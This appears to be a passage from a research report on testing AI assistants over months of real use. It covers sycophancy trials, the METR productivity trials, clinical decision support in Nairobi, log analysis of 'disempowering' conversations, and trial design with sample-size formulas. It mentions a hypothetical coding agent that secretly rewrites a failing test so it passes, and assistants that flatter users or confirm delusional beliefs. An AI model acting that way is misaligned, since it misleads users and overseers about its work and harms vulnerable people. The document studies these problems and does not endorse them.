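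People felt slightly better after talking to a warm AI than to a cold one, so a single session would have suggested a benefit. This difference in mood averaged 2.5 points out of 100 and shrank over the month. Neither the AI's warmth nor its memory made a significant difference to psychosocial health. The only significant result was that people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

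The other two trials had similar results. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being among the three AI groups, and the MIT–OpenAI trial found no effect of voice or topic on loneliness. The agreement is somewhat convincing because the three trials varied different things, although two of them used GPT-4o.

An average can still hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of participants, the share of susceptible users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, got worse by one standard deviation, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside Kirk and colleagues' interval. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. But trials of this size are poor at detecting rare reactions, and people in a crisis may be less likely to sign up for daily surveys or complete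 them.

### People who are paid to come back

Paying participants makes it harder to study wanting, because the best evidence that people want something is that they return to it without an outside incentive. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour plus a bonus for each completed week, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. A participant who had tired of the AI in week two would probably have kept talking to it, while an ordinary user would have stopped. The ratings in later weeks therefore include people who would have left if they weren't paid, which may make an AI's appeal seem to fade more than it does among people who choose to stay.

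Set topics have a similar effect. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people in the policy group couldn't turn to the AI after a bad day, and people in the personal group had to find something to discuss even when nothing was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may also talk differently when they know researchers are recording them, and that people who volunteer for such studies may differ from those who don't.

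Nearly all the outcomes are self-reports. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated preference for confiding in AI may not change whom people actually turn to. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has spent a month with an AI that claims to have feelings can easily see why a survey asks about sadness at parting. Measuring whether participants choose to say goodbye partly avoids these problems, but the results were less clear than the questionnaire results.

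Each trial also used only one base model, all available by 2024. Newer assistants may be better at keeping people interested or at encouraging them to see their friends. Neither the steered Llama nor the three versions of GPT-4o were trained on participants' ratings. These two trials therefore measured how an assistant changes its users, but not what happens when the assistant is then trained on the changed users' ratings.

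Three or four weeks is also short for the outcomes that matter most. A friendship may survive a month of slightly lower satisfaction but suffer after a year of it, or people may adjust within two months. The trials described here can't distinguish between these possibilities, though Mitchell and colleagues list one controlled 12-week study of intimacy and self-disclosure.

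## What do studies of ordinary use add?

Studies of ordinary use can measure outcomes that a testbed cannot, such as how long real work took, whether a patient recovered, and what a user thought of an answer after relying on it. They can also cover enough conversations to find problems that occur in fewer than one in a thousand. So far, they provide better evidence about usefulness than about alignment. An assistant is useful if people get better or faster results with it, even if it doesn't act as intended. For example, a coding agent may save a programmer an hour by secretly rewriting a failing test so that it passes, while an agent that follows all her instructions may slow her down.

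Some of these studies are experiments, but unlike the trials in the previous section, they don't assign people conversations.

### Asking again two days later

Most ratings of AI replies are collected before the user has acted on the reply. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a Chrome extension that also collects a later rating. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel or homework. If it does, the extension opens a window where the user can rate the reply for accuracy, trustworthiness and other qualities on a five-point scale.

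BITE then monitors the emails that she opens in Gmail. If one concerns the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the old exchange and asks for a new rating. It measures the overlap as follows:

overlap = number of words in both texts / number of different words in the two texts combined

The overlap has to exceed 0.5, which is difficult when the texts differ in length. If a conversation contains 300 different words and a hotel confirmation contains 100, the overlap can't exceed 0.33, so BITE would miss the booking. Even when an email passes the threshold, that doesn't prove the user followed the advice, as the researchers acknowledge.

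Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
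| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Only the trust result has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But even if nothing had really changed, five independent tests would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one such result. A simple correction would lower the threshold to 0.01, but the researchers don't report making one.

The effective sample is also smaller than 71 ratings. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose, which would almost never happen by chance if the ratings were independent. But the reported p-value is 0.068, which is what the researchers' test gives for four people whose average ratings all fell, so they seem to have tested one average per person. That is sensible, because a single sceptical user can supply many of the revisions, but it leaves so little data that the study shows little more than that the method is feasible.

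The study also had no comparison group that re-rated the same replies without a related email. Ratings that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, and asking people to reflect may itself change their opinions. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with her.

The interviews help explain what a second rating can reveal. One participant, an estate agent, relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues. She lowered her rating after one of them told her the policy had been repealed. She had learned that the answer was wrong, but what she wanted from the assistant had not changed. Another participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell how much these revisions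 reflect better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight.

### Faster or slower?

A later judgement can still be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

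The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When they did, the programmers mostly used Cursor's code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

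They also adjusted for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. The table applies the results to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | Time for a two-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
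| Measured | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The programmers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. The actual times were also self-reported, but the programmers recorded them task by task. The error appeared when they had to judge how long the work would have taken without AI.

This result may not hold for programmers in general. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, and they say AI might help considerably with small new projects or unfamiliar code. Some participants found work with AI less tiring, so they could reasonably prefer the tool even if it slowed them down.

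The trial measured usefulness and didn't test whether the AI followed the programmers' intentions, but it gives reason for caution about testing alignment by asking users. After weeks of experience, these programmers still misjudged the AI's effect on their working time by 39 percentage points, even though coding seemed a favourable case for user feedback.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

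METR started a larger trial in August 2025, when programmers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
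| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect. But for returning programmers, the change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up is larger than chance would usually produce. If the two estimates are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals, the p-value for the difference is about 0.02. This check is rough because six of the original programmers are missing from the second estimate and the tasks were different.

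METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of 21.5%. If she submits only the first seven tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

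METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a public forum, adds back the missing tasks and programmers under deliberately optimistic assumptions. This raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The higher figure shows how much selection could be lowering the estimate, but it isn't a best guess at the true effect.

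METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may explain part of the selection. Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) has since run one on the speed and value of people's work with AI, but regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Participants in the first trial had this difficulty.

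Alignment trials could have the same selection problem. If researchers asked users of a companion chatbot to stop using it for a month, the most attached users would probably be the least willing to take part.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark comes with optional advice, and a red alert requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

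*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

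| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a reduction of 7.2 percentage points. Together with the 13% relative reduction, this implies error rates of roughly 55% without the tool and 48% with it.

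These are large improvements, but the doctors judged written notes and did not see the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to record missing details can improve the notes more than the care. The study also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of coaching. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer serious warnings unresolved than clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. The difference grew after Penda coached the AI group and told them how they ranked against their colleagues.

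OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the doctors on the panel, and employed several of the study's authors. The doctors didn't know which group each visit came from, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings, so a test that relied on an AI judge would have overstated the benefit.

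Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Penda had reviewed 100 cases with an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. Its staff had also red-teamed the new version, deliberately trying to make it fail. But Penda learned only from use in the clinics that the new version became too slow when many clinicians used it at once, and that clinicians often ignored good warnings.

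This is the reasoning behind ARIA, the NIST programme described in the first section, which adds red teaming and field testing to model testing with pre-written prompts. The pilot's results differed between levels of testing, but the field testers had assigned tasks and nothing at stake, so they could not have shown, as the Penda study did, whether a busy professional would ignore the application's advice.

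### Better decisions, no better outcomes

The main outcome in a later randomised trial of AI Consult was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. The medical news outlet ReachMD reports that the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it.

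The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. The medical reference service epocrates reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Hospitalisations and deaths were also similar in the two groups.

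The trial can rule out a large short-term benefit but not a modest one. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 0.6 percentage points. The tool could therefore have prevented about a fifth of treatment failures or substantially increased them. The true margin is probably wider because outcomes for patients who see the same clinician are not independent.

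Better decisions may not have changed the result because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She says she would have sent the child home if AI Consult hadn't helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A child sent home with a heart defect might not have counted as a treatment failure two weeks later, so a short follow-up could miss this kind of benefit. A single case doesn't show how often the tool helps.

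The safety review provides the most direct evidence about alignment. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged more than 90% of them safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. This suggests that the tool mostly gave the kind of advice Penda intended. The trial did not find that the advice made patients healthier, but that is a question about usefulness rather than alignment.

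### One and a half million conversations

Trials of this size can miss rare problems, but a company's usage logs may contain enough conversations to find them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to analyse 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with it during one week in December 2025. Automated summaries let the researchers look for patterns without reading users' messages.

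The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would work against the user's grasp of reality or values.

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Distorted view of reality | The assistant confirms that a user's colleagues and the government are conspiring against her |
| Distorted value judgement | The user lets the assistant decide whether her partner is a bad person |
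| Distorted action | The user asks for every message in a romance and sends what the assistant writes |

Severe cases of the first type occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Those of the other two types were rarer, but each occurred at a rate above one in 10,000. A small field study would probably miss severe cases of all three types. A sample of 182 conversations, the size of BITE's, would have only a 13% chance of including a severe case of the first type.

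The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Distorted views of reality usually developed as the assistant repeatedly confirmed the user's suggestions and the user built on each confirmation, often over dozens of messages.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message written by the assistant and then regretting it. The researchers consider these figures likely lower bounds, because many users would not return to tell the assistant what had happened.

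However, classification errors could inflate such small figures. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers report that more than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for everything except severe cases. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these patterns exist than of how common they are.

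### When users approve

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This fits the GPT-4o episode described earlier, in which users also seemed to like a model that was too agreeable.

Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that was not their own, probably because regret was often one of the signs used to identify these cases. But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. This suggests a limit to delayed ratings like BITE's. The estate agent lowered her rating because a colleague corrected her, but a user who still believes a conspiracy theory two days later has no reason to do the same.

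The researchers then tested whether Anthropic's training might reward disempowering replies. They used 360 invented prompts and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed how common disempowering replies were. So the reward model didn't strongly favour these replies, although users' ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

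### Why the trend has no clear cause

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, and the new models may have contributed. But the share kept rising gradually for several months, whereas a change caused only by the models should have appeared more suddenly.

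Changes in the mix of topics don't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within high-risk topics. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

An improvement in the model could make risky conversations look more common. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 show a risk and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share of rated conversations that show a risk rises from 5% to 7.1%, although there are still 50 of them.

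The logs can't show which explanation is right because users were not randomly assigned to different models. They also can't show what a user would have believed without Claude. A transcript could look much the same whether someone who already thought his neighbours were spying on him sought out a chatbot that agreed, or a chatbot turned his passing suspicion into a firm belief.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so they could not follow the same person over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the model as an intervention and collect both conversations and psychological measurements of the users. With random assignment, such data could show whether a change in the assistant's behaviour changed its users.

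## How would one design a longitudinal field test of an alignment method?

A good design randomly assigns people to one of two assistants, lets them use that assistant for their own purposes for months, and measures more than whether they like it. This section works through an example trial, which tests whether an assistant trained to resist flattery serves people better after three months than the standard version. If both assistants stay fixed, about 470 people per group would be enough to detect a small average difference. A test of assistants that keep learning from their users could need many more people.

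### Stating the question

"Serves people better" is too vague to test. Researchers make such a question precise by defining an estimand, which is the exact quantity they want to estimate. For this trial it could have four parts:

- **Who:** adults who use an AI assistant at least once a week to talk through personal decisions.
- **Comparison:** having access to the flattery-resistant assistant or to the standard one.
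- **Outcome:** how well the assistant's help has turned out, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **When:** thirteen weeks after people get access.

The estimand is then the average, over all these people, of

*Y*₁₃(resistant) − *Y*₁₃(standard)

where *Y*₁₃ is the rating that a person would give in week 13 with each assistant. Nobody can spend the same three months with both, so the researchers estimate this average from the difference between two randomly assigned groups.

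They also have to decide how to treat people who stop using their assistant. Suppose the student from the first section gets tired of hearing that her portfolio needs work and quits the resistant assistant in week four. Her rating in week 13 still counts because the estimand above concerns access. Counting only people who kept using their assistant would make the resistant one look better, since those who disliked it most would have left. A developer choosing which assistant to release should normally include the people who quit, because some of its customers will quit too.

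The two assistants should differ only in how much they flatter. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't create a neutral assistant just by leaving out the instruction to agree with the user, because language models already tend to do so. They used a second call to the model to remove validating language from each reply. They then used automated measures and participants' impressions to check that each version behaved as intended.

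### Frozen or still learning?

The simplest choice is to keep both assistants unchanged during the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single dated version of GPT-4o throughout theirs, so any difference between the groups came from the instructions and not from an update. But the developer may have replaced both versions by the time the results arrive.

The alternative is to estimate the difference between two training procedures instead of two assistants. The developer would retrain each assistant only on approval from its own users, with a penalty for flattery added for one assistant. This would test the closed loop directly, and the result could stay useful after the individual versions are retired.

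The example trial freezes the weights and standing instructions but leaves memory on, because the released assistant would also remember its users. If an urgent security fix is needed, both groups should receive it on the same day.

### Assigning people

| Design | How it works | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel groups with repeated measures | Each person keeps one assistant, and researchers measure everyone several times | The question is about months of use |
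| Long-term holdback | The developer releases the new assistant but keeps a small random group on the old one | Effects may take a year or more, and the old version is safe enough to keep |
| Crossover | Each person uses both assistants in random order | Effects disappear soon after a switch |
| Stepped rollout | Groups switch to the new assistant on randomly chosen dates until everyone has it | The developer plans to release it to everyone but can't do so at once |
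| Micro-randomised trial | Whenever a certain situation comes up, chance decides how the assistant responds | The aim is to improve one behaviour, such as when to raise an objection |

Parallel groups suit the example best. A stepped rollout would provide less evidence about long use. If four groups switched in weeks 1, 4, 7 and 10, only the first would use the new assistant for all thirteen weeks. A micro-randomised trial could show whether people welcome an objection to their plans at a given moment. But everyone in it would get a mixture of agreement and objections, so it couldn't show what three months of either alone does to them.

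A crossover needs fewer people because each person is compared with herself, but the first assistant may affect how she judges the second, which is called carry-over. In an invented example, people who have used only one assistant rate the standard one at 70 and the resistant one at 66, while people used to flattery rate the resistant one at 60.

| Order | First assistant | Second assistant | Standard minus resistant |
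| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard first | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Resistant first | 66 | 70 | 4 |

The crossover gives an average difference of 7 points, but the difference between people who have used only one assistant is 4. A break between the two halves would help if the effect of flattery wore off quickly, but the trial is partly meant to find out whether it does. Crossovers work better for first impressions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' one-session test, people chose the assistant they tried first no more often than chance would predict.

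Holdback groups can run for much longer than a trial. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis et al., 2024) studied one that Facebook has kept since 2013. Facebook randomly assigns 0.5% of users to it at sign-up and shows them almost no ads. In a 2022 survey of 53,166 users, those who saw ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week, but they valued it about as highly. The median user with ads wanted $31.04 to give it up for a month, compared with $31.95 for users without ads, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which has an interest in this result.

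The same paper describes a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which the effect of audio ads on listening was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown. A three-month trial may therefore be too short to show some effects of flattery, so a developer could keep a small holdback group afterward to look for slower effects.

Experience sampling is a way of measuring participants, so it can be added to any of these designs, however they assign people. Participants get a short question at random times, such as whom they last talked to about a worry. Their answers depend less on memory than answers to a monthly questionnaire would, but frequent questions are a nuisance and may make people think more about how they use the assistant.

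### Novelty and learning

Most people in the trial would already be used to an assistant that agrees with them, so only the resistant one would feel new. At first they might find it refreshing or be annoyed by the change. This novelty effect may fade during the same weeks that people learn something lasting, such as how to ask for useful criticism.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, define a long-term effect as the one that remains after users have changed their behaviour in response to a product. At Google, where they worked, people who had seen many poor ads learned to ignore ads, while people who had seen good ones became more willing to click. These changes were hard to measure because they were small compared with the immediate effect of showing different ads, which varied with the season and with other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment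 design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that they found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

1. Before the test, both groups see the same ads, which checks that they start out alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees different ads.
3. Afterwards, both groups see the same ads again. Any difference that remains must come from what they saw earlier.

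This deliberately uses carry-over but gives no results until the test is over, so the team added a second comparison. Every day, they showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old ones, and compared this sample with users who had seen the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so only their history differed.

With assistants, the comparison might look like this, again with invented ratings.

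| Usual assistant | Assistant today | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | 70 |
| Standard | Resistant | 59 |
| Resistant | Resistant | 66 |

The immediate effect of the resistant assistant is 59 − 70 = −11 points. The learned effect is 66 − 59 = +7 points, because people who are used to the assistant rate it higher. The long-term difference is the sum of the two, −4 points. A one-day A/B test would have measured only the immediate effect.

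Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' learning levelled off over time, roughly following this curve:

learned effect after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

Here *L* is the final size of the effect and *k* is how fast people learn. If *k* is 0.05, they reach half the final effect in two weeks and 99% of it in thirteen weeks. If *k* is 0.01, they reach only 60% in thirteen weeks. Plotting the curve during the trial would therefore help show whether three months is long enough. Results of this kind led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

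The method will be less precise for assistants. Few people notice slightly different ads, but many would notice if their assistant suddenly began to disagree with them, so even a one-day switch has a novelty effect. An assistant's memory also carries over from one period to the next. The example trial ends with two weeks in which both groups use the standard assistant with an empty memory. If people who had the resistant assistant ask for criticism more often during those weeks, the people themselves have changed, since both groups are using the same software.

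### Choosing outcomes

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | A score from 0 to 100 after some conversations | People often approve of flattery |
| Delayed rating | A score in week 13 for how well the help turned out | People may never learn that advice was bad |
| Behaviour | Continued use, and whom people turn to for advice | More use can mean better or worse service |
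| Well-being | Established questionnaires on mood, loneliness and social ties | A small change is hard to detect in three months |
| Endorsement | Whether people approve of how they have changed | The assistant may have influenced their answer |

The delayed rating is the main outcome in the example because it comes closest to measuring whether the assistant helped. The browser extension BITE, described in the previous section, showed that collecting such ratings is feasible. The immediate rating is still worth collecting, mainly to see whether relying on it would have led the developer to the wrong choice.

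Politeness distorts what users do less than what they say, but behaviour is easy to misread. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, point out that a search engine with worse results can get more searches at first because people have to search again, though more of them eventually leave. Likewise, the student may talk to her assistant more because it helps or because it keeps her from deciding anything. A better behavioural measure might be whether she shows her portfolio to an employer.

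To measure how much people value Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each person a random sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to give it up for a month. Each choice had a 2% chance of being carried out, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The same method would measure how much people want to keep an assistant, but someone who has become dependent on its flattery might also demand a high price.

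Researchers can measure well-being with many scales that psychologists have tested on people. Mitchell and colleagues review these scales, including newer ones for emotional attachment to chatbots and compulsive use. They warn that programs that estimate a person's psychological state from their messages give only weak approximations, so the trial should use questionnaires.

Endorsement is the hardest to measure but may matter most when an assistant changes what people want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that recommender systems should serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and suggests asking users about these directly. Asking only at the end of the study isn't enough, because someone who has come to enjoy flattery may approve of the change.

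The researchers should therefore ask participants at the start to write down how they would like to handle criticism in three months and what changes they would regret. In week 13, participants reread their answers and say whether they are glad of how they have changed. If the student hoped to become more open to criticism, has done so and is glad, her earlier and later views agree. If she feared becoming dependent on praise, but has become so and now enjoys it, they conflict. The researchers should report such conflicts separately, because an average would hide them.

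### How many people?

For a difference in the week-13 rating, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of *d* = 0.20 on satisfaction with social life. Detecting a difference that small would take 392 people per group, or about 470 if 16% drop out, as happened in their AI groups.

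The developer may also want to know whether the immediate ratings of the two assistants move closer together over time. This requires a formula for a difference in trend, which Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give for medical trials:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [slope variance + error variance / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²] / difference²

The slope variance measures how much people's trends differ from one another. The error variance measures how much each person's ratings scatter around her own trend. The sum adds up the squared differences between each session's number *t* and the average session number *t̄*, so it grows quickly as the study gets longer.

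Suppose the difference in trend is 0.36 points per session, as it was between the warm and cold AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.8 for slopes and 15 for errors. These two figures are only illustrative, and a real trial should take them from a pilot study. With twenty sessions, the sum is 665, so

*n* = 15.68 × [0.64 + 225 / 665] / 0.1296 ≈ 119

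| Consecutive sessions | Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² | People per group | With 11% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 2,800 | 3,147 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 408 | 459 |
| 20 | 665 | 119 | 134 |
| 40 | 5,330 | 83 | 94 |

The 11% is about the dropout rate in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Dividing by 0.89 is slightly cautious, because people who drop out still provide some ratings before they leave.

The five-session study needs so many people mainly because it is short, not because it has few ratings. Five ratings spread evenly from the first session to the twentieth would require only about 199 people per group. Extending the study beyond twenty sessions helps less, because more ratings don't reduce the real differences between people's trends, and even an endless study would need 78 people per group.

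People may also differ more in how they respond to the resistant assistant than to the standard one. Zhao and Edland warn that researchers often overlook this kind of difference. If the standard deviation of slopes were 1.2 in the resistant group and 0.8 in the standard group, the twenty-session study would need 167 people per group instead of 119.

Ratings can move closer together while one assistant stays ahead, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a trend test doesn't answer the example trial's main question. The example trial should therefore recruit the larger number, about 470 per group, and treat the trend as a secondary result.

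### When the trend is not a straight line

The trend formula assumes that the groups move apart, or closer together, by the same amount in every session. Google's learning curves levelled off, and ratings of assistants may do the same. Morgan, White and Frost (2023), in *How important is the linearity assumption in a sample size calculation*, simulated medical trials to test how much this matters. They found that if a treatment's effect does not grow steadily, the chance of detecting it can be far from what the researchers planned.

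A test for a difference in trend could easily have missed Ibrahim and colleagues' main result, the shift towards asking AI for advice, because the shift appeared early and then stayed about the same.

Morgan and colleagues suggest a model that lets each group's average vary freely over time and then compares the groups at the last measurement. This model is less likely to detect a difference if the trend really is straight, but it doesn't depend on guessing the trend's shape correctly. It also fits the estimand in the example, which concerns week 13 and not how people changed before then.

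### Pre-registration and dropout

Researchers pre-register a trial by publishing a dated plan before they see the results. The plan for the example should name the delayed rating as the main outcome, give the exact statistical model and explain how the researchers will treat missing answers. Otherwise, with five outcomes and several ways to analyse each, they could easily find a result that favours one assistant.

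Ibrahim and colleagues list three departures from their plan, including the use of a simpler model for the weekly analyses. They had intended to let trends vary from person to person, but the model they used assumes everyone in a group has the same trend. In the twenty-session example, that assumption would remove the slope variance and reduce the required number of people per group from 119 to 41. If people's trends differ, the simpler model makes the evidence about trends look stronger than it is.

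Dropout is most harmful when it differs between the groups. Suppose both assistants serve people equally well. In each group, 20% of people are dissatisfied and would rate their assistant 40, while the rest would rate it 65, so the average is 60. If half of the dissatisfied people leave the resistant group and nobody leaves the other, the resistant group's average rises to 62.2, and its assistant appears better only because some of the low ratings are missing.

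Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still leave each group. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout (p = 0.36), which fits a comparison of only the three AI groups. Dropout was 16% in those groups and 10% in the group without AI, a larger gap than chance would usually produce if the groups were about equal in size. The gap is understandable, since people without AI had only two surveys to complete, and it doesn't affect the comparison between the sycophantic and neutral versions.

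The best protection against losing data when people quit is to keep surveying them after they stop using the assistant. The trial should pay participants for completing surveys rather than for having conversations. Then a student who quits in week four still has a reason to answer the survey in week 13, and researchers can analyze her decision to quit as an outcome.

### When participants affect one another

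The sample-size formulas assume that one person's assistant doesn't affect another person's results. This assumption fails if two classmates in different groups compare replies and the one with the standard assistant learns to ask for criticism. Such interference usually makes the assistants look more alike than they are. To reduce it, researchers can recruit people who don't know each other, or give everyone in a class or household the same assistant.

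Interference is much more serious if the assistants keep learning from their users. If everyone in a group shares one assistant, a few enthusiastic users might push it in an unusual direction, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the result came from the training procedure or from those users. They would need several copies per group, each learning from its own users.

Suppose that 2% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between copies trained in the same way. With *m* people per copy, the number needed in each group becomes:

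*n* = 392 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.02]

With twenty copies per group, this gives about 32 people per copy, or 640 per group and 1,280 in total. With ten, it gives about 178 per copy, or 1,780 per group and 3,560 in total. With seven, no number of people is enough, because adding users to one copy doesn't show how another would have turned out. The 2% is a guess and these figures don't allow for dropout, but a company that wants to test a way of updating should plan for many copies rather than many users per copy.

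### When to stop

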